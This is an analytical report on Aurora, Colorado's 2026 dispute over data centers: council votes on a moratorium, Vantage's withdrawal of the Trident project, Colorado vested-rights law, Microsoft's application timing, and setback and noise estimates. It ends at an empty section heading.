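Absences could explain the canceled meeting, but they are a less natural explanation for the moratorium's later failures at two regular meetings. A higher threshold would explain all three setbacks even if only Coffman changed position, and the loss of one supporter would also explain them.

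Vantage then asked the city to wait while it looked for another site. Harford's report on the request quotes an official, apparently Coffman, who refused to support "any delays" to a moratorium or to rules that would prevent "another Trident situation". But Vantage's search gave any council member who was already reluctant a new reason to hold off, because Aurora could avoid both the data center and a legal fight if the company left on its own.

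The council rejected the moratorium on October 26. "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," Zimmerman told members while his neighbors cheered, according to Harford's *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'* (2026). Zimmerman was unfair to include Coffman, who had spent three weeks trying to stop Trident. It is unclear how the other members voted or what reasons they gave that night.

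### The tax-incentive ban

Coffman tried again at the next regular meeting, on November 9. The day before, Sentinel Colorado published Alvino's op-ed on behalf of construction workers, so the council was hearing from organized labor as well as the neighbors.

The second attempt failed too, but the council advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers, according to Harford's *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push* (2026). A city gives such an incentive by waiving or refunding some of the tax a company would owe, such as sales and use tax on its servers.

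Coombs pointed out that the council could already "vote on every sales and use tax incentive" that came before it. She was right that a ban would add little legal protection, since a council majority could reject an incentive without a ban and could usually repeal a ban to approve one. Coombs had supported the pause in August and opposed Gardner's narrower rules, so she was not defending the industry. She may have thought the ban was a weak substitute for a moratorium.

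A ban on incentives could still help a city negotiate. Developers often ask several cities for offers and play them against each other, and a city with a public ban can refuse without seeming to reject one company. Repealing the ban would also attract more attention than approving a single deal on a crowded agenda. But a ban could have kept Trident away from Windler only if the project depended on a tax break, and it is unclear whether it did.

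### The moratorium that passed

By November 18, the council was preparing to vote on another moratorium and a rule on relocating Trident, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026). The council passed the moratorium on Monday, November 23. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed," Coffman said, as quoted in Harford's *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027* (2026).

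The vote count is unclear, as are the names of any members who changed sides after November 9. But two changes could have won over a reluctant member. Before the vote, Vantage had agreed to move, The Denver Focal reported, so the moratorium would no longer block a project whose developer might sue. The moratorium also had an end date, unlike the one Coffman had been seeking in October. The end date answered the objection he had raised in August and gave other developers a date to plan around.

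The moratorium lasts about ten months, through September 2027. The six-month version that came off the agenda in August would have run out in February. The moratorium is meant to give officials time to write rules, and they were already working on some, including a proposal on distances from homes that was due before the council two weeks later. It is unclear whether the moratorium covers the whole city or only some zones.

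The Denver Focal describes it as a pause on new data center construction, whereas Wiles' August resolution would have paused new applications. A pause on construction could also hold up projects the city is already reviewing, which a pause on applications might let continue. Bergander had taken the coming vote and Vantage's decision to mean that the fight was over, and said, "It took the stress off us."

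## Could Aurora have stopped Trident, and why did Vantage leave?

Aurora probably couldn't have refused Trident just because the neighbors and the mayor opposed it. Vantage had already filed its site plan, and a Colorado city has to judge a plan by the rules in force when it was filed. The council could have blocked the project anyway, but if Vantage had sued, the city would most likely have had the weaker case. Vantage gave up the site before that happened, and pressure from the neighbors is the best-supported explanation.

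### Which rules applied to Trident

Colorado law protects developers when they file an application and again when it is approved. The protection at filing was the one that mattered here. A city's decision to approve or refuse an application "shall be governed only by the duly adopted laws and regulations in effect" when it is submitted (FindLaw, *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 24. Government State § 24-68-102.5*). The rule was still in force in 2026 (Counsel Stack, *Colorado § 24-68-102.5*).

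To get this protection, an application must be "substantially complete", according to the definitions in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-102*. City staff were reviewing Trident's site plan in October, so Vantage had filed it before the council passed the November moratorium or settled how far data centers should be from homes. Aurora could have argued that the filing was incomplete, but requests for corrections wouldn't prove that, since staff make them in any ordinary review.

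Vantage might even have claimed an earlier date. When a city reviews a development in stages, the protection starts with the first application. If a court had counted a master plan for Windler as the first stage, Trident would have come under even older rules.

The 2022 rezoning didn't protect the project by itself, because zoning alone creates no vested right, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103*. A council can zone land for data centers and later reverse that decision, provided no developer has filed a plan in the meantime. Vantage's 35 acres nearby, which Baxtel lists as a "land bank", were therefore more exposed to new rules than the Trident lot, assuming Vantage had filed no plan for them.

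A vested right is the stronger protection that comes with approval. It lets the owner finish the project as approved, and the city can't use new zoning or a moratorium to delay the work. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-105* lists three exceptions: the owner consents, someone discovers a serious hazard that couldn't reasonably have been found before approval, or the city pays compensation. The owner must still obey general rules such as building and fire codes. A tighter noise limit for every property in Aurora would probably count as a general rule, but a setback for data centers alone would not.

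Under Aurora's own additional rules, a developer must request vesting in writing when it files, and the right lasts five years, according to the City of Aurora. Even when staff can approve a plan without the planning commission, the planning director must hold a public hearing before granting a vested right, and the city must publish a newspaper notice at least 10 days ahead. So if Vantage had asked for vesting, residents would have had a chance to speak, although they could easily have missed the notice.

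The council's options narrowed at each stage:

| When the council acts | Can new data center rules stop the project? | What the city risks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer files | Yes | Little under these laws |
| After filing, before approval | Only to protect public health and safety immediately | A lawsuit, and a court order to apply the old rules |
| After approval with a vested right | Only under one of the three exceptions | Paying the owner's costs since approval |

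In the autumn of 2026, Trident was in the middle row.

### The grounds for saying no

Aurora's safest way to refuse Trident was to find an existing standard that the project failed. How easy that would have been depended on which of the three subareas on the city's planning map the site was in.

In Subareas A and B, most large projects go to the planning commission for a hearing. The commission must decide whether the plan reduces harm to the surrounding area "to the degree practicable" and whether the buildings suit their surroundings in size and scale, according to the City of Aurora's *Development Applications*. Neighbors could have used those tests to object to fans, generators and 430,000-square-foot buildings. They would have been more likely to win sound walls than a refusal, because a developer can reduce harm as far as practicable and still leave some.

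Opponents have far fewer grounds for blocking a project in Subarea C. Staff approve a plan there if it complies with the city's standards, the master plan and any earlier conditions on the land, unless the developer wants major adjustments. Staff also decide some industrial projects in the other two subareas if they are at least 300 feet from a residential zone. A planning director who refused a compliant plan because hundreds of people opposed it would have struggled to defend the decision in court.

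The city's case would have been strongest if Windler's zoning made data centers a conditional use. The commission can approve a conditional use only if it "will not change the predominant character of the surrounding area". A large data center beside a new subdivision could plausibly fail that test, but it is unclear whether Trident needed this approval.

The council could also have relied on the exception for health and safety. State law lets a city apply a new rule to pending applications when the rule is "necessary for the immediate preservation of public health and safety". Diesel exhaust is a health issue, so the argument wasn't absurd, but it would have been hard to show that the need was immediate. Trident was planned for 2028, its generators would have needed state air permits, and the city could have addressed noise through its existing limits. The council had also rejected a moratorium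 in August, October and early November, and Vantage's lawyers would surely have asked what had changed since then to make the matter urgent.

Aurora's third option was to pause its review without refusing the plan. The ban on delaying a project by moratorium appears in the section on vested rights, and the section on pending applications doesn't mention moratoriums, so Aurora could have argued that legislators meant to allow a pause before approval. Vantage could have replied that a moratorium is a new law, and that only the laws in force when it filed governed its application. Vantage's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a city could avoid the filing rule by pausing any unpopular project until it had written rules to forbid it.

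### What a lawsuit could have cost

Coffman was willing to risk a lawsuit. The amount at stake depended heavily on whether the city had already approved the plan.

An example with invented amounts shows how the formula in state law works. Suppose Aurora had approved Trident with a vested right in December and halted it in March, and between those months Vantage had spent $12 million preparing the land, $5 million on engineers and lawyers, and $3 million on loan fees. The city would have had to pay Vantage $20 million plus interest to keep the halt in place. It would have owed nothing for design work finished before approval or for any fall in the land's value.

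Before approval, the same formula gives zero because it counts only costs incurred after approval. Vantage could have sought damages on other grounds, for example by claiming that Aurora had effectively taken its property. Such claims are usually hard to win when the owner can still sell the land or build something else on it.

A court would more likely have ordered Aurora to finish reviewing Trident under the old rules. The city would have paid its lawyers, lost about a year, and then faced a developer with less reason to offer quieter fans or cleaner generators. Coffman's position was therefore less financially reckless than it sounds, but it was a poor way to keep Trident out for good.

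A lawsuit had drawbacks for Vantage too. A customer that wants computers running in 2028 may not wait for a ruling, and even if Vantage had won, it would have needed the city's cooperation for years. After approving a site plan, Aurora still reviews construction drawings and drainage, and it issues the building permit and the certificate that lets people occupy the building.

### Vantage's search for another site

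By October 22, less than four weeks after residents packed the council meeting, Vantage was looking elsewhere and had asked the city to hold off on new rules and a moratorium. Vantage had good reason to ask for this if it really wanted to move, though the request could also look like a stalling tactic, since a delay would have helped the company if it stayed.

Vantage's legal protection applied only to the Windler lot, so a move would mean a new application under the rules in force at the time. A moratorium on new applications would have blocked the project at every other site in Aurora but probably let it continue at Windler. Residents shouted "shame" when the council rejected a moratorium on October 26, but the measure could have made it harder for Vantage to leave Windler.

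Vantage hadn't committed to moving the project by early November. Its spokesman, Mark Freeman, said in Harford's report of November 6 that "no decision has been made to relocate the project." *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Vantage Data Centers to Invest $2 Billion* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) lists him as the company's press contact. Sentinel Colorado used the same sentence in its November 18 report on the coming votes, but it may have come from the earlier statement, so it is weak evidence that Vantage was still undecided that week.

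On November 24, the day after the council passed its moratorium, Focal News, crediting the local television station 9News, reported that Vantage had withdrawn its proposal. According to The Denver Focal, the company had already agreed to move when the council voted, so it went from "no decision" to a decision in at most 17 days.

### The relocation rule

The council was due to vote on a relocation rule for Trident along with the moratorium. The rule's terms are unclear, and so is whether it passed. A moratorium would have blocked the new application Vantage needed in order to move, so the rule most likely offered the company a way around it, such as an exemption for a project that gave up its site near homes.

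An exemption of that kind would have been a sensible trade. Vantage would have given up the one site where the old rules protected it, and Aurora would have kept the project's tax revenue without a lawsuit. People near the new site could fairly have complained that the city was making an exception for a data center that other residents had just driven out. Other developers might have objected too, unless the council had written the rule to cover any project that moved away from homes.

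If the rule passed in that form, Vantage may be able to file for another Aurora site during the moratorium. If it failed, the company may have to wait until after September 2027 or build outside the city.

Vantage's new site is also unclear. It could be near Powhaton Road, which runs north and south through the less developed land east of E-470. Sentinel Colorado indexed its November 18 report under "Powhaton Road", but the road could have come up for another reason.

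### Withdrawing, moving and selling

News reports describe Vantage as having withdrawn its proposal, abandoned the site and decided to move. Each of these would leave the neighbors in a different position.

The project's opponents would benefit most if Vantage formally withdrew its application. That would end the city's review under the old rules, and a later plan for the same lot would have to meet whatever standards Aurora had by then. If Vantage only stopped working on the application, it could try to revive it. The city's file for case DA-1707-46 should show which happened.

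To move the project, Vantage has to find land, electricity and approval somewhere else. It can start looking without closing the old application, and a cautious developer might keep the first site in reserve until the second was secure. Miller was understandably delighted that Vantage had "decided to move", but the decision alone didn't guarantee that the Windler lot would stay free of data centers.

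Focal News could not say what Vantage planned to do with the site or whether another developer would step in. If Vantage sells the land, the buyer could propose a different data center there, which would face the moratorium and any new distance rule if the old application is gone. If that application is still open, the buyer might try to take it over, since state law treats a landowner's successors as landowners too. *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws Plans*, published by The Denver Focal (2026), describes the withdrawal as removing one project from the "immediate pipeline", and the evidence supports little more than that.

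### Why Vantage left

Vantage abandoned the site because of community concerns about nearby neighborhoods, according to Harford's *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026). That is presumably the company's own explanation, and it needs other evidence to support it, because companies like to appear responsive and few would announce that they had lost a customer or couldn't get enough power.

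The timing supports this explanation. The politics shifted a great deal between the September protest and Vantage's October request, while the city's legal position barely changed. Vantage could have had doubts about Windler before the protest, but it began its public search only afterward.

The moratorium is a weaker explanation for Vantage's original decision to look elsewhere. The company was already searching when Coffman lacked the votes to pass one, and it kept searching after the council rejected it. The renewed push in November could still have hurried Vantage. If the relocation rule offered an exemption, the company had a reason to commit before the approaching council vote.

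It is therefore plausible that Vantage left through a deal with the city, though it may have agreed to go without any firm promise in return. A deal wouldn't explain why the company wanted to leave, and neither would finding a better site. Vantage was still looking for one in October, so finding it could explain when the company withdrew but not why it was looking.

The record contains no evidence of a shortage of power or customers. A company with no tenant would have little reason to look for another site, and Vantage had just raised money for early-stage projects. Xcel's proposed charges for large customers would have applied at any other site in its territory. Power could still have been a factor if the grid connection at Windler was slow or expensive, but that is speculation.

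Focal News attributed the retreat to community pressure over "energy use and transparency", while Harford attributed it to the nearby neighborhoods. Harford's account deserves more weight because she had covered the dispute for months, and Focal News didn't have the project's location or size. Her account also fits Vantage's decision to look for a new site rather than offer to use less power.

### The Landover Mall site

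That autumn, a community campaign in Prince George's County, Maryland, similarly blocked a $5 billion data center planned for the site of the demolished Landover Mall, according to *An unexpected activist emerged to help block a $5 billion data center* (Abamu, 2026). The development could have covered more than 80 acres, compared with Trident's 108. Taylor Frazier McCollum, one of the campaign's leaders, had lived less than a mile from the site and had been evicted after a pay cut.

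In both places, people living close to a large site organized against a particular project. McCollum's background also suggests that these campaigns are about more than protecting house prices. Someone who has lost her home has no property value to protect, but she can still care about the air, the noise and what her county does with its land.

It is less clear who gave way in Maryland. Abamu credits residents with blocking the project, yet a photo caption with the story still calls it a "possible data center" and describes its size "if the project is built". That suggests the county or the developer could reverse the halt. Vantage's departure looks firmer because the developer itself chose to leave. It did so only eight weeks after the crowded council meeting, whereas QTS gave up its part of the Virginia project only after years of lawsuits. Vantage was at an earlier stage, with its plan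 still under review and time to look elsewhere, so leaving probably cost it much less than it would have after construction began.

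## Was the timing of Microsoft's application suspicious?

The timing was probably not very suspicious. Microsoft had bought land in the area more than four years before it filed the application in October. When it filed, Vantage's plan for Windler was still under review and the council was voting down moratoriums. Microsoft may have rushed a late revision to get it in before the November vote, but it had almost certainly conceived the project before that autumn.

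The neighbors had good reason to wonder about the timing, because they learned of events out of order. They celebrated the moratorium and Vantage's departure, then heard about Microsoft's application days later. Voltgrid News' *Microsoft Aurora Data Center* (2026) reports that CBS Colorado broke the story on November 29, using documents from the city's website.

### The dates

Along with its application, Microsoft filed a subdivision plat, which is a map dividing land into lots. The city later sent a letter setting the "processing start date" for a review cycle. The sequence looks like this:

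| Date | Microsoft | The council and Vantage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Buys about 260 acres near Denver's airport | |
| August 10, 2026 | | Council rejects a pause on data centers |
| October 5 | | Coffman moves to halt Trident |
| October, exact day unknown | Files the application and the plat | |
| October 26 | | Council rejects a moratorium |
| November 9 | | Another attempt at a moratorium fails |
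| November 18 | | Sentinel Colorado reports that a new vote is coming |
| Friday, November 20 | Revises the application | |
| Monday, November 23 | City starts the review cycle | Vantage drops the Windler site, and the council passes the moratorium |

Microsoft therefore filed at least 23 days before Vantage withdrew, so it wasn't moving into a gap that Vantage had left.

The claim that the review began "hours before" the vote is accurate, but the reports give only the date the review cycle started, not the time. The "hours" refer to the gap between the working day and the evening meeting.

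The accusation is also milder than the coverage suggests. The Denver Focal, reworking CBS Colorado's reporting, wrote that Join Unite's members thought the timing "raises questions", and its headline described the application as "slipping in". But in the remarks it quotes, Miller and Bergander talk about what Microsoft plans to build and who should regulate it, and neither accuses the company or the city of anything.

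Voltgrid News reported that Microsoft told CBS Colorado it would respond but hadn't done so when the station published. Microsoft also didn't answer The Denver Focal's request for comment for its December 7 story. As of November 29, the city hadn't said whether the moratorium covered Microsoft's application.

### What Microsoft was doing in 2022

The date of the land purchase is the most useful fact in the dispute. CoStar News' *Microsoft's Big Denver Land Deal Is Latest Sign of Tech Industry Push* (2022) reported on March 31 that Microsoft had bought the 260 acres. According to Baxtel, the land had belonged to the developer L.C. Fulenwider and lies directly south of Denali Logistics Park, an industrial development northeast of 60th Avenue and E-470. The land is therefore at or very near the site in the new application.

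It also matches the land in a March 9, 2022 decision by Aurora's planning commission, which changed Fulenwider's master plan to fit a data center on the east side of E-470, just north of 56th Avenue. The council had until March 28 to call up the decision, and CoStar's report appeared three days after that deadline. The City of Aurora's summary of the hearing doesn't name Microsoft, but the seller, location and dates match closely enough that a coincidence is unlikely. A buyer who wants land for a data center has good reason to wait for such a decision before paying.

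Most of the commissioners' recorded comments in 2022 were about the fence. One thought it would look much better than chain link with barbed wire, and the chairman was happy that a data center was coming to Aurora. Four years later, this record makes it hard to argue that Microsoft invented the project to get ahead of a moratorium, though the company could still have chosen its filing date with the council in mind.

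### Did Microsoft rush?

Microsoft had a motive to file early. Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban* reported that the council had come within one vote of a pause in August, and by October the mayor was trying to pass one. Later that month an attempt to hold another vote on the moratorium failed 6–5 because it needed seven votes, according to Voltgrid News. Any developer with land in Aurora could see that the rules might change soon and that it was safer to file before they did. The best evidence for a rush is that Microsoft had held its land since 2022 and filed in the month when the argument peaked.

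That evidence isn't strong. Engineers usually need months to prepare a site plan for a building this large, since they have to work out the grading, drainage and utilities. Much of the work behind an October filing was probably under way by the summer. Microsoft also had good enough reason to build in 2026 because of the AI boom, whatever Aurora's council was doing.

The November 20 revision looks more suspicious than the original filing. Microsoft submitted it two days after Sentinel Colorado reported the coming vote, on the last working day before the vote. If the October application was substantially complete, Microsoft had little to gain by hurrying, because Colorado law already required the city to apply the rules in force when the company filed. But if that application had serious gaps, the revision may have decided whether Microsoft had a valid one in time.

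The dates are consistent with a routine resubmission. The revision came between 20 and 50 days after the filing, which is plausibly enough time for staff to find problems and for Microsoft's engineers to fix them. Thanksgiving fell on the following Thursday, a plausible reason to finish by the 20th.

The November 23 review cycle may not have been the first. If staff had already returned comments on the October version, the city had been reviewing the project for weeks before the vote, and the timing that upset people would look much less suspicious.

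There is less evidence that the city did Microsoft a favor. Staff chose the start date and almost certainly knew that a vote was coming, but they chose the next working day after the revision arrived. Holding the application until Tuesday would have been harder to explain, and Microsoft could have complained that the city had stalled it to let the moratorium take effect.

So the likeliest story is an ordinary resubmission of a long-planned project, perhaps with somebody at Microsoft keeping an eye on the council's calendar. A few records could change that assessment:

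| Record | Would suggest a rush or a favor | Would suggest routine |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of meetings before the application | The first meeting took place in September or October | Meetings began before the August vote |
| Staff's response to the October filing | Staff found it badly incomplete | Staff accepted it and asked for ordinary corrections |
| Emails between Microsoft and the city, November 18–23 | Either side mentions the vote as a deadline | They discuss only drawings and fees |
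| Start dates for other applications that autumn | Other developers waited a week or more | Staff usually start on the next working day |

Residents can request most of these under Colorado's open records law. The comparison with other applications would be the fairest test of the city's conduct, because it doesn't require written evidence of a motive. It would also help to know when Microsoft first asked Xcel for power, though the utility may not release that date.

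Even if all the records indicate that the timing was routine, the neighbors have a reasonable complaint about how they found out. The city had an application for a second data center, about a mile from the first, for at least three weeks while residents filled council meetings to argue about data centers. City staff knew about the application, and whatever Microsoft's motives, it is worth asking whether any council member also knew before voting on November 23.

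### Why the project may go ahead

The moratorium exempts data centers whose development applications the city had already accepted, Voltgrid News reported, citing Sentinel Colorado. Trident was one of them. Microsoft's application probably qualifies too, because staff would have had little reason to start processing it before the city accepted it. On December 1, Harford said the company was moving forward despite the moratorium.

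The area that the moratorium covers is less clear. It bars new data centers "west and south" of the intersection of Powhaton Road and Interstate 70. Microsoft's site is west of Powhaton Road but north of the interstate. If the ban covers only land that is both west of the road and south of the interstate, it excludes Microsoft's site. It would also exclude Trident's site, which would be strange after a two-month fight over Trident.

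More likely, the council left open only the corner of the city northeast of that intersection. That would fit The Denver Focal's description of a pause across "most of the city", and it would have given Vantage somewhere to build. Microsoft's site would then be inside the paused area, and its project would depend on the exemption for accepted applications.

The exemption only lets the review continue. Microsoft still needs the city to approve its site plan and its plat. Like Trident, it would then need a building permit, state air permits for any large generators and enough power from Xcel.

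The site plan is the main chance to stop or change the project, and it may never reach a public vote. According to the City of Aurora's 2022 summary, the land is in Subarea C, where staff usually decide site plans unless the developer asks for major adjustments. Microsoft has less need to ask than most developers because the commission already granted three adjustments for the data center's security fence in 2022. Those adjustments were the only reason the master plan change needed a hearing.

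This is awkward for Join Unite. Bergander told reporters that residents needed a "level of commitment from the zoning committee", but there may be no committee for Microsoft to make commitments to. Residents could still get a hearing in one of these ways:

- Microsoft might ask for major adjustments beyond the fence.
- The building might need conditional use approval. The land has two kinds of zoning, an airport district and a mixed-use airport zone, and staff said in 2022 that both allowed a data center. But the city's rules on data centers may have changed since then.
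- The council might call up the site plan after staff approve it.

A call-up would at least force a public discussion, though the council would have to judge the plan by the same standards the staff use.

### One building or several?

CBS Colorado reported the data center's size as about 385,000 square feet. A week later, The Denver Focal reported 1.5 million square feet, citing plans submitted to the city. The smaller figure is safer to use for the current application.

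The Denver Gazette, citing Vantage's own filings, reported that Trident would have had 1.5 million square feet, according to Voltgrid News. That number may belong to a different project, since a writer covering both projects in one story could easily have swapped their sizes. It also conflicts with the 860,000 square feet that Baxtel lists for Trident. If the Gazette is right, the rough range for Trident's power demand rises from 80–325 megawatts to about 140–570.

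It's also possible that both figures for Microsoft are correct, with one describing a building and the other a campus. Four buildings of 385,000 square feet would total 1.54 million. That possibility worries Bergander, who asked in The Denver Focal's November 29 story, "Is this just the first building of five buildings?" He wanted a "Reader's Digest version" of the site plan that would explain any later phases.

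He is right to ask, because few companies would buy 260 acres to use nine. A one-story building of 385,000 square feet would cover about nine acres, or 3% of the land Microsoft bought in 2022. Microsoft's plans elsewhere also suggest that it will use more of the land. In October 2026 it applied to build three data centers on 349 acres in Rome, Georgia, with 1,659,000 square feet and 422 megawatts of capacity, according to Baxtel. At that density, the Aurora land would hold about 1.2 million square feet, or roughly three buildings like the one in the application.

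Nobody has published a figure for the Aurora site's power demand, but it can be roughly estimated from the Georgia project. At the same ratio of power to floor space, one building of 385,000 square feet would need about 98 megawatts, more than twice what Denver International Airport uses, and three would need nearly 300. These estimates are loose because Microsoft might install equipment in Aurora that uses less power, but even with a single building, Microsoft would be a large new customer for Xcel.

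The plat is probably the quickest way to check whether Microsoft plans more buildings. It likely does if the plat creates one modest lot beside a large tract, or several lots of similar size. Residents could learn less from a single lot covering the whole site, because a campus can stand on one lot.

The moratorium's exemption covers applications, so a second building that isn't in the current application would normally need its own site plan and be subject to whatever rules Aurora has by then. Microsoft might argue that later buildings are stages of a development it has already started. It would help residents to get the company's plans in writing before it does.

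### Across the street from Windler

Zimmerman, who had fought Trident, told The Denver Focal that Microsoft's site is "literally across the street" from land zoned for homes. He added that the entire area is residential, which is an overstatement. If the site is the one from 2022, it is zoned for airport-related and mixed uses, and the master plan set aside most of the land between E-470 and Harvest Road, to the east, for industry. The land across 56th Avenue could still be zoned for homes, as he said.

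He isn't against data centers in general, and says he uses AI himself, but he objects to the location. "It belongs further out, just that simple," he said. Wiles largely agreed, saying that "history is repeating itself" and that she hoped to find Microsoft some space a little farther from "our Windler neighbors". The state regulation Miller wants could help with future projects, but a law passed in 2027 would come too late for an application filed in October 2026 unless legislators applied it to pending applications.

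Wiles's request may be easier to meet than it sounds. "Across the street" describes the edge of the property, and The Denver Focal doesn't give the distance from the planned building to the nearest house. If Microsoft owns the land from 56th Avenue up to the logistics park near 60th, the site runs about half a mile from south to north. A building at the southern end could stand a few hundred feet from future homes, while one at the northern end would be closest to warehouses. Moving the building would require new drawings and probably another review cycle, but Microsoft wouldn't have to buy land or leave the site.

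## How far from homes should data centers be?

Wiles and Zimmerman both wanted Microsoft to build farther from homes. On December 7, 2026, two weeks after passing the moratorium, the council was due to consider a proposal to ban future data centers within 750 feet of residentially zoned land and require conditional use approval for those between 750 feet and half a mile away. The Denver Focal published its story before the vote, and the result is unclear.

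Both distances are defensible, but neither guarantees quiet. A loud data center could disturb sleep at 750 feet, while a well-designed one might be barely noticeable there. Aurora would protect people better if it also limited noise, including the low hum that ordinary noise limits tend to miss.

### Why the rule measures from zoned land

The 750 feet would start at land zoned for homes, even if no one has built there. If the rule measured from existing houses, a company could put a data center beside an empty residential lot, and a home builder could later put houses 100 feet from its fans. Wiles wanted to prevent that. She called the proposal "the best bet to protect folks' business and to protect our future homeowners". Businesses would benefit because a data center farther from residential land would be less likely to draw complaints from people who moved in later.

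The rule would still have gaps. A future council could rezone the land next to a finished data center for houses. People also live in places without residential zoning, such as apartments in mixed-use districts. Whether those count would depend on the ordinance's definitions.

Measuring from empty land also puts more of the city off limits. A 750-foot ban around a square 160-acre residential tract would rule out about 220 acres of surrounding land, and a half-mile ban would rule out about 1,140. This helps explain why the proposal requires only case-by-case approval at the longer distance.

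### The debate since August

Both resolutions before the council on August 10 included setbacks, but the reports on that meeting give no distances. Gardner said he wanted "appropriate safeguards, both for residents and businesses", according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora City Council rejects data center moratorium*. Wiles' version also mentioned special or conditional use permits.

Council members started drafting the rules later that month and soon disagreed about whether small data centers should face the same standards as large ones. Coffman thought the rules could vary by size, according to Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations*. Horton wanted the city to look more closely at noise, even though "it may be costly".

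Wiles told The Center Square, in a story carried by Kiowa County Press, that she strongly supported larger setbacks but that the "end results will favor large business over community concerns." She also said Aurora had plenty of industrial and warehouse land, so nobody needed to build a data center next to a neighborhood. Sentinel Colorado reported that the council stalled on setbacks in mid-September.

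The December proposal, which Wiles called "a good compromise", combined a fixed ban with the conditional use approval she had sought in August. It is unclear whether Gardner or the other members who opposed her in August agreed. Zimmerman cared more about distance than about other protections, saying "Distance is what protects us."

### What the neighbors would hear

Data centers' cooling fans hum steadily, and their backup generators are much louder when they run. Susan Jurges hears both from her house in West Jordan, Utah, across the street from three data centers run by Aligned Data Centers. By her own tracking, the generators start at random times of day or night and sometimes run for more than two hours. They had run nearly every day for two weeks, according to WSB-TV's *'I literally just leave my house'* (2026), a reprint of a Salt Lake Tribune story. She said she could have lived with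 losing her view of the mountains, but she leaves the house when several generators start at once.

A 10-decibel increase in noise means ten times the sound power, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Human ears are less sensitive to low-pitched sounds than to mid-pitched ones, so most noise limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which subtract about 21 decibels from a tone at 90 hertz (90 vibrations a second) and about 35 from one at 40 hertz.

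A 90-hertz tone at 60 decibels therefore counts as 39 dBA, low enough to meet a night limit of 45 dBA. But people can hear that tone at about 30 decibels. Even if a house's walls reduced it by 15 decibels, the remaining 45 decibels would be easy to hear in a quiet bedroom.

Walls block low-pitched sound less well than high-pitched sound. Sound gets through a wall by pushing it back and forth, which makes the air inside the home vibrate. A heavy wall resists this, but low-pitched sound pushes in each direction for longer and so moves the wall more. As a rule of thumb, a simple wall blocks about 6 decibels less each time the frequency halves. Low-pitched sound also bends around outdoor sound barriers because its waves are long. A 90-hertz wave, for example, is more than 12 feet long.

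*Noise & Infrasound*, a guide for residents published by the city of Linn Valley, Kansas, explains that A-weighted readings alone can understate low-frequency sound. It recommends adding C-weighted readings, which discount low frequencies very little, and measuring narrow frequency bands separately, both day and night.

### Measurements and health

Nelson Acoustical (2025) measured noise in neighborhoods near data centers in Prince William County, Virginia. In February, the firm reported low tones, especially at 90 hertz, that were probably audible indoors but too weak to feel as vibration. In the Wellington Glen neighborhood, traffic drowned out everything from the data center except a strong tone at 40 hertz.

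The firm thought people could probably pick out the data center's sound by concentrating on it, sometimes involuntarily, because they had learned to recognize it when it was louder. It also suggested that they might mistake similar traffic noise for the data center. Both explanations seem plausible, so a resident could sincerely report a hum but be wrong about its source.

After several days of monitoring in May in another neighborhood, Great Oaks, Nelson Acoustical judged the estimated indoor level acceptable against the 30 dBA recommended for sleep, but considered the low-frequency noise "borderline at night". The firm found that Great Oaks sounded broadly similar to a street with only traffic noise, so it concluded that traffic was the main source of noise there and that it needed more measurements to work out the data center's share.

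Aurora could easily have the same problem, because E-470 runs near both the Trident and Microsoft sites. The city could make later disputes easier to settle by measuring the noise, including low frequencies, for a few weeks before construction.

The health evidence is strongest for lost sleep. Loud noise at night can cause sleep deprivation and worse performance at school or work, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI). EESI lists children, the elderly, shift workers and people with chronic illnesses among those most likely to suffer.

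The evidence is much weaker for the claim that data centers make people ill through infrasound, sound too low-pitched for most people to hear. Linn Valley's guide says it is inaccurate to present this as established fact, because little research connects measured exposure in homes near data centers to particular illnesses. BGR's *How Far Away Can You Hear AI Data Centers?* also found too little evidence to settle whether low-frequency noise harms health. Aurora doesn't have to wait for an answer before making a rule, because noise that regularly wakes people up is a good enough reason for one.

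### How much quieter is 750 feet?

Sound from a small source spreads over a larger area as it travels, so its level falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The drop in decibels between 100 feet and a distance of *d* feet is 20 × log₁₀(*d*/100). If a data center's equipment measures 75 decibels at 100 feet, the level would drop by 17.5 decibels to about 57 at 750 feet, and by 28.4 decibels to about 47 at half a mile (2,640 feet).

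A typical house reduces outdoor noise by roughly 25 decibels with the windows closed and 15 with them open. At 750 feet, a bedroom would therefore get about 32 decibels with the windows closed and 42 with them open. At half a mile, it would get about 22 and 32. The recommended level for sleep is 30 dBA, so 750 feet is slightly too close even with the windows closed, and half a mile is far enough only if they stay closed.

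The 75-decibel figure is an assumption, and it affects the noise at homes as much as distance does. Reaching 45 decibels outdoors would take about 3,160 feet with that equipment, but only 1,000 feet if the developer bought quieter fans that cut the equipment's noise by 10 decibels.

A large site can depart from the formula in several ways:

- A long row of fans is not a small source. Each of Trident's buildings could have been about 650 feet long. If fans along the whole length produced 75 decibels at 100 feet, the level would be about 61 at 750 feet and 51 at half a mile, 4 decibels more than the simple formula gives.
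- Noise from several machines adds up. Ten identical generators running together are 10 decibels louder than one at the same distance.
- Weather can carry sound farther. On a clear, still night, the air near the ground is often cooler than the air above it, which bends sound back down toward houses.
- Buildings, earth banks and soft ground can make a site quieter than the formula predicts, though they do less against low notes.

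Living half a mile from a data center doesn't guarantee quiet. Michael Gentile, who lives about that far from one in Vineland, New Jersey, said the noise was driving him and his wife crazy and that she couldn't sleep, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*. The operator's chief executive called the residents' concerns overstated. Buying the nearest homes is an expensive way to create a setback later, but he said the company had acquired most of those a few hundred feet from the building and that employees would live in them.

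### What other places require

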